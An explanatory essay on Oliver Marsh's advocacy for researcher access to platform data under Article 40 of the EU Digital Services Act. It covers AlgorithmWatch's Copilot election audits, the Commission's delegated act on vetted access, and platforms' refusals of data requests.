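# Oliver Marsh on researcher access to platform data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

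## What Article 40 provides and why Marsh wants outside access

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law that regulates online services. It places the heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with more than 45 million users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Each year, the companies that run them must assess the systemic risks their services create. Under Article 34, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and minors. Article 40 gives outside researchers a way to study the same risks with the companies' own data. Oliver Marsh, who until recently headed technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates algorithmic systems, argues that researchers need a legal right of access that works in practice, and he has filed requests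 to test whether Article 40 does.

Marsh wrote his doctorate at University College London on emotion and reason online. He then joined the British government, where he helped set up the Rapid Response Unit, a counter-disinformation team in 10 Downing Street, and later studied online harms for several think tanks. AlgorithmWatch hired him in 2023 to lead a project called "Auditing Algorithms for Systemic Risks". He said in AlgorithmWatch's *New audits for the greatest benefits possible* that the DSA names risks but leaves open what makes them systemic and how to measure them. The project was to develop ideas of what a good audit would look like. His job also included fitting the organisation's research to its campaigns, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Dr. Oliver Marsh (he/him)*, so he writes as an advocate as well as a researcher. He has since moved to Demos, a London think tank, whose staff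 page *Oliver Marsh* lists him as associate director for digital policy from November 2026.

### The two routes

Article 40 contains two routes to data, and the main difference between them is who decides.

Paragraph 12 covers access to public data, which is what people can already see on a service, such as posts and how many times users shared them. Marsh argues in the February 2024 article *Got Complaints?* that researchers need this access because nobody can find all the relevant accounts and sift their output without proper tools. With an interface that software can query (an API), a researcher can search by topic, rank posts by engagement or see which accounts are doing the most to spread a story.

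The researcher applies directly to the company. Applicants need not work at a university, since the law, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, expressly includes people at non-profit bodies. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and request only the data they need for research on systemic risks in the EU. The company must then give access without undue delay, in real time where that is technically possible. Paragraph 12 sets out no grounds for objection, so a company can refuse only by finding that the applicant fails one of the conditions, which the company itself checks. Rejected applicants can turn to a national regulator or to the Commission, but the Commission does not give opinions on single cases. It looks for signs of a systemic breach, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic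 Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

Vetted access, under paragraph 4, reaches a company's internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the "delegated act" that supplies the detailed rules for this route, lists examples including records of what individual users saw, the data behind recommendations, and the results of pre-launch tests of new features. The conditions are stricter than under paragraph 12, as applicants must belong to a research organisation as EU copyright law defines one and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They may also study whether a company's measures against a risk are effective, which paragraph 12 does not cover.

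Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. They may apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU establishment makes the decision. For most of the large companies, that country is Ireland. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days either to send the company a "reasoned request" for the data or to tell the researcher why it will not.

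The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it has no access to the data or that disclosure would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The coordinator rules within another 15 days. A company that disagrees with the ruling can ask for mediation, but the coordinator does not have to take part and is not bound by the outcome. Commercial considerations can change how access is given but do not justify an automatic refusal. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, calculate that the stages take at most 175 working days in total, close to nine months, though the coordinator can extend the first stage if it gives reasons.

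Vetted access was due to begin on 17 February 2024, the deadline for every member state to have a coordinator in office. Marsh warned that month that many coordinators would not be ready, including the Irish regulator and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. He still announced a request to Microsoft for chatbot data, reasoning that using new rights helps to resolve open questions about them. The Commission had not yet adopted the delegated act either. It had called for evidence in spring 2023, but it published a draft only in October 2024 and adopted the final text in July 2025. The rules came into force on 29 October 2025, about twenty months after the original date, and researchers could then apply through the Commission's portal. By then, the European Parliament election of June 2024, one of Marsh's reasons for urgency, was over.

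### What researchers had before

Earlier researchers either relied on companies' consent to use their data or worked without it. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, in *Open Sesame?* (2026), recall that access often depended on knowing someone inside a company, having money for data brokers, or having a colleague who could scrape data (collect it automatically from a site), usually in a legal grey zone.

AlgorithmWatch had experienced this itself two years before Marsh arrived. In March 2020 it launched a browser add-on that copied volunteers' Instagram feeds, and about 1,500 people installed it. The group inferred from their data that Instagram probably encouraged users to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people with pictures that contained no text. Facebook, Instagram's owner, denied both findings. AlgorithmWatch says Facebook told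 it in May 2021 that the project broke its terms of service, which forbid automated collection, and spoke of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the matter. Facebook also objected on privacy grounds, because the feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, and pointed to its published code. It ended the project on 13 July 2021 because it could not risk a court case against a company of Facebook's size.

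Facebook denied having threatened a lawsuit. Its spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had looked for ways to let the work continue without violating users' privacy. No court ever tested either side's position. Whichever account of the meeting is right, a small organisation gave up its research because it could not afford to find out whether the research was lawful.

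Researchers lost other access without any confrontation. In 2023, after taking over Twitter (now X), Elon Musk replaced free data access with a charge of $42,000 a month, a price that Marsh says even Microsoft found too high. Meanwhile, Facebook's parent company, Meta, was cutting back CrowdTangle, the main tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it has since closed it. CrowdTangle had always had gaps. In *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle*, AlgorithmWatch complains about metrics such as "reach", which Facebook did not make public and outsiders therefore could not check.

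### The argument for a right

Marsh argues that companies control the evidence about their own systems, that outsiders cannot check the risk assessments companies write about those systems, and that companies can withdraw whatever they share voluntarily. He concludes that access must be a right that does not depend on a company's goodwill.

AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!*, an unsigned article from October 2025, cites the research scientist Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, who suggests that research without access to platform data is like research on climate change in which only fossil fuel companies have the emissions data. If anything, the comparison understates the problem. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air themselves, but personalised feeds differ from one user to the next, so researchers have no common public source to sample.

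Outsiders can already learn something about platforms and chatbots. The Instagram volunteers showed this, and anyone can type questions into a chatbot and mark the answers. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, accepts that such audits are fairly easy to run but explains why they are not enough. The risk to society depends on how often a prompt goes wrong and how many people use it, and an outside audit can estimate only the first. A prompt that goes wrong one time in a hundred could be a high risk if millions of people use it, while one that produces a harmful answer matters little if no real person would ever type it.

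In early 2024 Marsh complained that companies had written their first risk assessments but only the Commission could read them. By October 2025 the first round was public, and AlgorithmWatch found that it was out of date and provided little information. Publication helps, but readers still have no independent figures to compare with the companies' own. Klinger and colleagues say the same of companies' transparency reports on foreign interference and hate-related content, whose numbers one "simply had to take" on faith.

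AlgorithmWatch's *Call for Evidence*, an unsigned 2023 text, states that nobody can rely on platforms to share data consistently. Marsh makes a milder and probably stronger case against relying on voluntary sharing in Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Europe's Digital Services Act*, an early 2024 interview with the funder of his project. He says society has been "too reliant on platforms to 'do the right thing'", when they may not want to, may not know how or may be badly prepared. Only the first reason assumes bad faith, so the argument also applies to a well-meaning company, which could change its owner or its prices next year.

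Article 40 only partly meets the conclusion. Companies still decide who gets access through the public route. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 61%. Klinger and colleagues cite these figures, which come from the companies themselves and don't include common reasons for rejection, so the rise could reflect better applications or companies more willing to grant access. A regulator decides who gets access through the vetted route, but researchers have to specify the internal data they want without knowing what the company holds. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) still finds significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to research on systemic risks.

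Privacy is the most serious argument against outside access. A record of everything a person saw on a social network is among the most sensitive kinds of data, and Facebook's privacy objection to the Instagram project was not absurd just because it suited the company. Article 40 addresses privacy by allowing the regulator to set conditions on access, such as requiring researchers to work inside a secure system that the data never leave. This seems sound in principle, but Seiling and colleagues point out that many institutions lack the technical capacity for such safeguards, and that without cooperation between them, vetted access could become a privilege of the richest institutions.

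The argument also does not show that access changes what companies do. Data may let a researcher establish that a harm exists, but then a regulator has to act on the finding or the company has to accept it. Facebook, for example, denied what AlgorithmWatch found on Instagram. AlgorithmWatch's example of the DSA changing a product is TikTok's decision that its TikTok Lite rewards programme would not meet acceptable standards of risk in the EU. That decision resulted from the law's rules on risk, and AlgorithmWatch does not credit it to researchers' data. AlgorithmWatch also writes that the DSA alone will not produce a better internet.

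### The censorship charge

Some US politicians reject the law altogether as a tool of censorship. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report that follows one from July 2025, argues that European pressure on platforms' content rules changes what Americans can say, because most large platforms have a single set of rules worldwide. It argues that the DSA backs this pressure with fines of up to 6% of global revenue. Its most pertinent evidence comes from TikTok's internal documents. In 2024 the company introduced rules against, among other things, "marginalizing speech" and "misinformation that undermines public trust", and a company document described the changes as "mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act".

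Marsh's reply came before both reports, in the interview of early 2024. He said that the DSA exists to make platforms conduct "responsible business operations" and that it does not determine what legal content they may host. AlgorithmWatch responded directly in October 2025, after the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, held a hearing, and called the charge a misrepresentation.

Marsh's distinction is a correct reading of the statute. But the TikTok documents remain relevant, because a company that must reduce a risk to public debate may well do so by removing or demoting lawful posts, which is also a choice about operations.

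The charge of censorship is much less plausible against Article 40 than against the rules on risk, because Article 40 requires companies to disclose data and doesn't require anyone to take anything down. Researchers can also use this access to look for excessive removal, since freedom of expression is among the rights that Article 34 protects, and the delegated act lists archives of moderated content among the data they may request. In February 2024, writing about the online effects of the war in Gaza, Marsh listed "unwarranted censorship" as a danger alongside hate speech and disinformation. The committee's staff nonetheless present the Commission's December 2025 fine on X as the culmination of a campaign to control speech, whereas Klinger and colleagues link it to X's failure to give researchers public data.

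Marsh is less alarmed about fake posts than the charge suggests. Asked in 2024 about the fear that floods of them, perhaps made with AI, will trick people into changing their votes, he called himself "a little sceptical". He said the story "risks patronising voters and ignoring their real concerns", though he thought this could happen in a close election. He also worried that inaccurate messages would drown out sensible ones, and thought algorithms that rank posts by engagement were already clearly boosting polarising rhetoric. How much any of this matters depends on what people saw, and researchers need the company's records to find that out.

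## The Microsoft chatbot request and the advice to the Commission

Marsh's first test of vetted access grew out of a study of Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. The Commission had designated Bing as a very large search engine, so Microsoft had to assess the risks it posed to elections. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, another non-profit that investigates algorithms, asked the chatbot about the October 2023 elections in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. Their report *Generative AI and elections* (2023), which does not list Marsh as a contributor, found that 31% of the labelled answers contained factual errors, 39% evaded the question and 30% were accurate. About half of the answers were wrong if the evasions, which include answers with a disclaimer, are left out.

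Some of the errors, such as wrong election dates, could have misled voters directly. The chatbot also sometimes invented scandals about candidates, which could have hurt them. In Hesse it often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate, though he had left politics more than a year earlier. The answers did not improve as the vote approached. The researchers asked 13 times who was standing in Hesse and got a correct answer about one time in five.

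Researchers used automated browsers to gather 5,759 question-and-answer pairs, and thirteen coders labelled 1,374 of them. Microsoft's checks against automated visitors interrupted the work so often that the team could use only 867 of the 3,515 prompts it had written. Romano, Angius and colleagues (2024) released 5,561 of the pairs with the labels in *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, so other researchers can check the coding.

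The team shared its first results with Microsoft, which said it had corrected some answers. The researchers then repeated the prompts Microsoft had seen, along with 14 it had not, to see whether the company had fixed individual answers or the underlying fault. A month after the company's announcement, little had changed.

Like any outside audit, the study could not measure how people used the chatbot. Political scientists and journalists had helped write the prompts by guessing what voters would ask, and only Microsoft had the records to check those guesses.

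### From vetted access to the election guidelines

On 15 February 2024, two days before vetted access was due to begin, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics announced they would request Microsoft's data. In the press release (AlgorithmWatch, 2024), Marsh said the data would let them explore "the real scale of the issue, and the effectiveness of Microsoft's mitigations". His counterpart at AI Forensics, Raziye Buse Çetin, added that even a failed request might be useful, because it could reveal administrative barriers that needed fixing.

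Regulators could not yet process such a request without the delegated act. But the Commission was drafting guidelines on how very large services should protect elections. AlgorithmWatch told the Commission that the guidelines could be a weakened but useful substitute for a fully working DSA. It also asked for figures on how many people query chatbots about particular topics, broken down by time and place. The Commission published the guidelines in March 2024, according to ExchangeWire's *EU Publishes Election Risk Guidelines Under Digital Services Act* (2024).

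Microsoft eventually supplied some data. AlgorithmWatch later called the process an "Article 40(4)-style request under the DSA Election Guidelines". That seems accurate, because the researchers asked for the kind of internal data that vetted access covers, but no regulator approved them or ordered Microsoft to comply.

This case is awkward for Marsh's argument because he got the data through the kind of cooperation he says researchers should not have to depend on. However, Microsoft was under pressure. In March, the Commission had asked the company about the risks of Bing's AI features. In May, it followed up with a legally binding request for internal documents because it suspected that Bing had breached the law (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). A Microsoft spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company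 had been "fully cooperating". Microsoft had no legal duty to help researchers, but the Commission's scrutiny gave it good reason to do so.

### What prompting showed and what Microsoft's data added

AlgorithmWatch ran a larger study around the 2024 German state elections in Thuringia and Saxony (1 September) and Brandenburg (22 September). Working with the data analysis firm CASM Technology, it tested Copilot, Google's Gemini, and two of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In August, Marsh (2024) published interim results from 107,021 answers in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*. The full study, AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, covers 817 prompts and 598,717 responses collected between 29 July and 30 September. The companies have long since replaced the versions the study tested.

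Copilot was the only one of the four that the researchers could question automatically through the chatbot itself. It blocked about 35% of questions in August and about 80% by the end. It blocked around 80% of questions about election processes, but sometimes only 2% of those about parties or candidates. These rates are hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 80%, which may mainly describe the questions about processes. Only 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot gave had clear errors, and 93% included links, mostly to reliable sources. This looks like a large improvement on 2023, although the questions and the coding were different then.

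The other models did worse. About 30% of GPT-3.5's answers and about 14% of GPT-4o's were inaccurate. Gemini's error rate was 45% before the first two elections and 60% before the third. The models had particular trouble with subjects they had little information about. They invented names for a new party, the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, and merged candidates with other people of the same name. But all of them reliably rebutted calls for violence against politicians.

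All of these findings came from prompting, whereas Microsoft's usage data showed how many people were asking about the elections. In the four days around each election, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were probably about the vote. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether these people wanted help deciding how to vote or were just looking for the results.

The 2023 study lacked even this limited information. If Copilot answered half of 4,000 queries and got a tenth of its answers wrong, about 200 wrong answers would have reached users around each election, in states with well over a million voters. The real number could be different, and this estimate leaves out everyone who asked earlier in the campaign. But it suggests that Copilot was a small danger to these particular elections, and that access to data can ease concerns as well as confirm them.

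### Did the research improve Copilot?

AlgorithmWatch says its research substantially improved the safeguards against German-language election misinformation in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. It reported its findings on the September 1 elections to the companies, then checked their models again during the Brandenburg election and found that only Copilot had changed.

The timing and the contrast between companies both support the claim, but the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Google's chatbot already blocked election questions very effectively in a browser, so Google had less to fix. The researchers also tested Gemini and the GPT models through APIs, not through the chatbots, and a company could have tightened its chatbot's safeguards without changing its API's answers.

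Microsoft had other reasons to act. The Commission had sent it a binding request only a few months earlier, and when AlgorithmWatch asked for comment in August, the company said it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems. AlgorithmWatch had also told Microsoft about errors in 2023, with little effect. Something besides the research had changed since then, and pressure from the Commission is an obvious possible explanation. Most likely, AlgorithmWatch showed Microsoft where its safeguards were failing at a time when the company had reason to fix them.

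Even if the research led to most of the improvement, the usage data probably did not. AlgorithmWatch found the weak safeguards by prompting Copilot, which it could do because the chatbot allowed automated questions. So the case is good evidence for letting outsiders test chatbots, but it does not show that access to internal data made a chatbot safer.

### One chance to ask, and answers nobody sees

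AlgorithmWatch described two obstacles. The first was having to specify the data it wanted more or less blind. Researchers usually look at a first batch of data, notice what is missing and ask again. Here AlgorithmWatch mostly had "one shot", and the process was uncertain for Microsoft as well. With another chance to ask, the researchers might have requested data that separated people choosing a party from people checking the results.

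The second obstacle was the use of APIs. An API can return different answers from the chatbot built on the same model, because the company may use different settings or put different hidden instructions before the user's question. Google made this objection in August 2024, saying that it could not reproduce Gemini's answers in the app or browser version, and that in its own tests the chatbot had blocked election questions as intended.

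In its final study, AlgorithmWatch largely concedes the point, accepting that Gemini's errors should not have affected normal users. But it asks why Google did not apply the same safeguards to the API, especially as the company was building Gemini into other products such as search. The question is reasonable, but a headline about chatbots spreading falsehoods overstated the case against Gemini, because the evidence came from an interface few voters would ever use.

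The same dispute came up again before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the website.

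Comparing the two versions is the right way to settle such a dispute, but researchers can do it at scale only if companies let them automate questions to the chatbot itself. Mozilla Foundation's *The DSA must ensure public data for public interest research* (2023), a letter that AlgorithmWatch and other organisations signed, had already argued that API access should be a minimum and should not rule out other methods, such as automated collection or data that users donate. Copilot's 2026 result is also a reason not to assume that the 2024 improvement lasted or extended beyond German elections.

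### What AlgorithmWatch asked for and what the Commission adopted

AlgorithmWatch advised the Commission twice on the delegated act. Its first submission, in 2023, came before Marsh's request and set out six areas. The second, in December 2024, drew on the experience with Microsoft. AlgorithmWatch called the Commission's draft a strong starting point and pursued three aims: accurate data from companies, access for a wide range of researchers and methods, and regulators who draw on expert advice and use their powers fairly. An annex collected other researchers' suggestions for the list of data they could request. The table compares the six areas and the 2024 request for accurate data with the Commission's final text.

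| Request | Adopted act |
|---|---|
| A broad base of vetted researchers | Applicants must belong to a research organisation, but an employment contract is only one way to prove it |
| Documents on how companies govern their systems | The examples of data include content moderation systems and records of changes to them |
| Checks on companies' requests for exemptions | The regulator must consider whether the company has substantiated its reasons, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether safeguards reduce it |
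| Reliable access to public data | Outside the act, which covers only vetted access |
| Protection of independent research from companies | Companies may not add their own limits on storage or standard analytical tools; no protection for researchers who collect data themselves |
| Independent advice for regulators | Regulators may consult independent experts but do not have to |
| Accurate data | Companies must supply documentation such as codebooks and changelogs; no independent check of the data |

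AlgorithmWatch got at least some of what it asked for on most points, though often in a weaker form than a campaigner would want. It is impossible to say how much of this it caused. The Commission received 133 contributions to the first consultation and 109 to the second, according to its memorandum to the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025). The October 2024 draft, European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2024), already contained the optional experts and the tests for companies' objections, so those cannot have come from the December submission.

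One change does help researchers who doubt a company's public data. Under the draft, they could request internal data only if no other source would serve their purpose. The final text lets them justify a request by showing that data from another source is unreliable or in an unsuitable format.

### The industry's objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology firms, wanted companies to have more say over who gets their data. In its response, *Digital Services Act (DSA) Implementation* (2024), it argued that companies should see a researcher's whole application, including the funding and security plans, and be able to comment before the regulator decides. It also wanted applicants to work or study at an organisation based in the EU. It warned that hackers could target researchers who hold sensitive data, and asked for clear legal consequences if researchers failed to protect it.

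The Commission refused the main request. Companies still see a summary of the application, and the act does not require the research organisation to be in the EU. This seems right, at least for the summary. In *Researcher access to platform data*, an account of a workshop of researchers and lawyers, Albert (2024) reports the fear that even naming the risk under study could tip off a company, which might then alter its system before the research began. Researchers in the Bing study withheld 14 prompts for a similar reason, since a company that knows exactly what they will examine can fix that part and leave the rest unchanged.

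CCIA Europe's concern about data breaches is harder to dismiss, because the act itself sets no penalties for researchers who misuse or lose the data they receive. The act does require regulators to check applicants' security plans in some detail, and EU data protection law covers personal data, but that law would not cover a leaked trade secret.

The industry won some smaller points. Companies have three working days, instead of 24 hours, to tell the regulator that access has begun or ended. The draft gave regulators five working days to check that an application was complete and another 21 to decide on it. CCIA Europe objected that five days was too short for a review, though that limit covered only the completeness check. The Commission replaced both deadlines with a single one of 80 working days, which will give regulators time for a proper review but make researchers wait much longer.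 CCIA Europe also asked that companies should not have to create data they do not hold, and the final text gives non-existence as an example of a valid reason for not supplying data.

The draft had also required each company to publish an overview of the data it holds. CCIA Europe called this a burden and a security risk and wanted the Commission to remove it. The Commission kept the requirement as a "data catalogue", but told companies to consider confidentiality when they publish one. Catalogues do not have to be complete, and researchers may ask for data that is not in them. No rule required a catalogue when AlgorithmWatch made its request, but Microsoft's *Providing Bing datasets access for researchers* now includes a summary of one for Bing.

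### Does the act solve the "one shot" problem?

A catalogue should help researchers make a better-informed first request, but it does not let them look at the data and then revise the request. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* lists the difficulty of specifying unseen data as a problem that the final text leaves unresolved.

Albert's workshop had also criticised the rules on disputes. Under the draft, only a company could ask for mediation, and it proposed the mediator. Researchers who received incomplete or useless data had no clear remedy. In the adopted act, the company and the regulator must agree on the mediator, and the regulator may invite the researcher to take part. But only the company can start the process, so researchers who receive bad data still have no equivalent way to complain.

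The German elections in Saxony and Brandenburg were three weeks apart. If a researcher had realised from the Saxony data that they needed a different breakdown, the regulator could have taken 80 working days, or about sixteen weeks, to process a new application before the company received it. A helpful regulator might arrange something faster, and the act doesn't forbid a company from answering a follow-up question, but researchers would again depend on goodwill.

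Article 40 applies only to designated services, which creates a further difficulty with chatbots. Copilot was part of Bing during the 2024 study. On 1 October, the day after the study ended, Microsoft launched a separate consumer service called Microsoft Copilot, and its DSA report on Bing (Microsoft, 2025) gives figures for Copilot in Bing only up to 30 September. If researchers had requested the same data a few weeks later, Microsoft might have objected that the law no longer covered the product.

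When the Commission published the act in July 2025, Marsh's *New Data Access rules are here* called the way it was written "quite promising", because researchers could work with their national regulators to get data while protecting users' privacy. But he said the act would have to be used before anyone could tell whether it worked. Many platforms had so far complied poorly with other parts of the DSA, including the rules on public data, and he thought regulators would need to be firm with them.

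## Public data: X's refusals and the request for the most-viewed posts

In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch asked several companies for public data to help it find "non-consensual sexualization tools". These apps and websites, often called "nudify apps", use AI to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch's *Let's Stop Nudification Apps Together!* describes a plan to build software that detects posts and accounts promoting such tools, to report them to the platforms and to document how they spread. The project covers X, Facebook, Instagram and the Google and Apple app stores.

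In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh describes accounts that offer to undress people in photographs, rank the available tools or run competitions for credits to use them. The accounts barely hide what they do, and many have hundreds of followers and names that include words like "Nudify". AlgorithmWatch reported a post to X in which an account asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. X replied that the post broke no rules.

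X refused the data request because the application "fails to demonstrate" a link to the systemic risks in Article 34. That reason is hard to defend, because Article 34 names gender-based violence and, as Marsh pointed out in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Non-consensual intimate image abuse is booming in Europe*, a 2024 EU directive counts sharing intimate images without consent as violence against women. Even if AlgorithmWatch had explained the link badly, X could have asked for clarification. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a German research project that tracks applications under Article 40, found the same wording in many other refusals. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form on 23 July and later emailed individual employees, but Marsh had received no answer when he wrote about the case in early 2026.

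Apple and Google supplied app store data fairly readily, and AlgorithmWatch's first tests suggested that the most obvious tools were hard to find there. Meta offered access through its official research tool, but Marsh calls the conditions burdensome, and some make it hard to report the offending content. He gives Meta some credit for blocking searches for "nudify" and suing one provider, but cites Indicator's reporting that the problem is still widespread on its platforms.

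The stock wording of X's refusal suggests that X handled most applications this way, so the refusal is not good evidence that X had something to hide on this subject.

AlgorithmWatch continued by asking the public to report tools through an online form, and passes these reports to the platforms. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, platforms have removed some of the tools, but others reappeared soon afterwards, and many reports got no response. The public's reports can provide examples, but they cannot show how common the tools are or how many people see them.

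Around the start of 2026, X's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by generating pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis. AlgorithmWatch probably could not have foreseen this from X's data, because its project focused on accounts that promoted other tools. But the scandal showed how little outsiders can measure. Marsh cites one estimate of tens of thousands of sexualised posts by Grok and another of potentially millions. These estimates may cover different things, but X could produce a better figure from its records.

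### The request for the most-viewed posts

On 3 October 2025, the day before the DSA's third anniversary, AlgorithmWatch, the Mozilla Foundation and the Collaboratory led a "mass request" under Article 40(12). They asked Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, YouTube and X for daily lists of the 1,000 most-viewed public posts in each EU country. About 20 organisations took part, according to an AlgorithmWatch post that the forum user gi1242 shared in *Demand the Data*. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) was one of them.

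View counts matter because they measure what people saw, while likes and shares measure only how some of them reacted. Mozilla Foundation's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X* cites a random sample of YouTube videos in which 4% received 94% of the views. Researchers who sample posts at random will therefore mostly study posts that hardly anyone saw, and those who search by keyword will find only what they thought to look for. A daily list of the most-viewed posts could reveal a health scam or a foreign influence campaign that nobody was looking for. It would also show, or at least help researchers find, the posts that a platform's recommendation algorithm had spread most widely.

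A high view count does not prove that an algorithm promoted a post, because people also reach posts through searches, links and accounts they follow. Lists of the most-viewed posts also would not have helped much with nudification tools, since an account with a few hundred followers is unlikely to reach a national top 1,000. AlgorithmWatch has itself warned that defining risk by the number of viewers could exclude many important problems.

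All five companies (LinkedIn, YouTube, Meta, X and TikTok) refused the request, though TikTok first said it was considering it. Mozilla Foundation reports these answers without the companies' reasons, so the refusals cannot be judged individually.

The companies could have raised one serious objection, that a ranking of posts by their views in a given country is internal data, which Article 40(12) does not cover. The posts are public, and many display their total views, but users cannot see how many of those views came from, say, Portugal. AlgorithmWatch described the request as "pushing the boundaries", which seems fair.

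Before the refusals, Marsh had said in AlgorithmWatch's *Reality check and a special present* (2025), "we are prepared to challenge that decision". The organisers responded to the refusals with a public petition. Mozilla Foundation's account of the campaign does not mention a lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator. A petition puts some pressure on the companies, but a legal challenge could have helped settle what counts as public data.

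### How often companies refuse

Published rejection rates for X vary widely, partly because they come from different periods and small groups of volunteers. For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) gathered 180 survey responses through professional associations and research networks, then interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. Most applications in the survey were still pending.

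The Collaboratory's tracker also depends on voluntary reports. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a March presentation of its results. The later press figures come from Wired's July 2026 article *European Researchers Say Big Tech Is Blocking Access to Their Data*, which also circulates as Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) describes the tracker's results for X in the same month. A further figure comes from the Commission's decision against X, analysed in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026).

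| Source | Date and basis | X | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimizuka and colleagues | Survey completed before the interviews began in October 2024 | 31 applied, 9 accepted, 9 denied | 21 applied, none accepted, 10 denied |
| Marsh and Seiling, from the Commission's decision | May 2024, number of applications redacted | 4.7% accepted | No figure |
| Bruns | Tracker, March 2026, number of applications not given | About three quarters rejected | About three quarters approved |
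| Wired | Tracker, July 2026, 46 applications in total | 11 of 23 rejected | 11 of 13 approved |
| Samuel | Tracker, July 2026, number of applications not given | No applicant given direct access | No figure |

X probably does not accept about half of all applicants, although Wired's figure suggests it does. Of the 46 applications, 20 were approved and 14 were rejected, which leaves 12 without a decision. If Samuel is right that X approved nobody, those 12 were all applications to X. The March figure of three quarters does not fit either account, so the tracker may have contained different cases then, or its organisers may have counted them differently.

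LK Seiling, who coordinates the tracker, told Wired that the true rejection rate is likely to be higher because reporting is voluntary. Voluntary reporting could also make the rate look too high, since people with a grievance have more reason to report. AlgorithmWatch's guide *Accessing Public Data from Online Platforms & Search Engines* also asks applicants to report their requests because dubious rejections can support enforcement. Seiling is not a neutral observer, having written about the X decision with Marsh and coordinated a project that helped to lead the mass request.

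None of these samples supports a precise rate, but the accounts of what X told applicants are consistent. X told one of Mimizuka and colleagues' interviewees that a study of hate speech fell outside the scope of the DSA, and she found no way to contest this. At the time of the interviews, TikTok was turning away researchers based outside universities, but it now seems to approve most applicants. It told Wired that it had approved 130 EU applications in the second half of 2025.

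Individual refusals can still do harm. About a month before the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, Adriana Iamnitchi of Maastricht University asked TikTok for data on the promotion of Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate who won that round. TikTok refused, partly on the grounds that her team had not shown that they were established researchers. It later took action against more than 27,000 fake accounts in a network promoting Georgescu and his party. Iamnitchi believes that with the data, her team might have found out who was behind the content. Nobody can know that now, but Article 40 was supposed to make this kind of research possible.

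### Gaps in Meta's and TikTok's data

Researchers who get access may find the data poor. AlgorithmWatch says that it tested a transparency tool Meta made for the 2024 European Parliament election and found it "riddled with issues", and that TikTok's API has had many problems with accuracy and usability. Mimizuka and colleagues heard similar complaints. One researcher counted 12 videos on a politician's TikTok profile for one month, but the API returned 10 the first time and 9 the second. Others ran into frequent server errors, and one found Meta's secure environment so cumbersome that he was giving up on it.

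Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, measured the gaps more systematically. They set up automated accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed them, and then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's API supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser, and the missing fields included labels for moderation and AI-generated content. The full study, *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026), concludes that the tools do not support meaningful independent audits of systemic risks.

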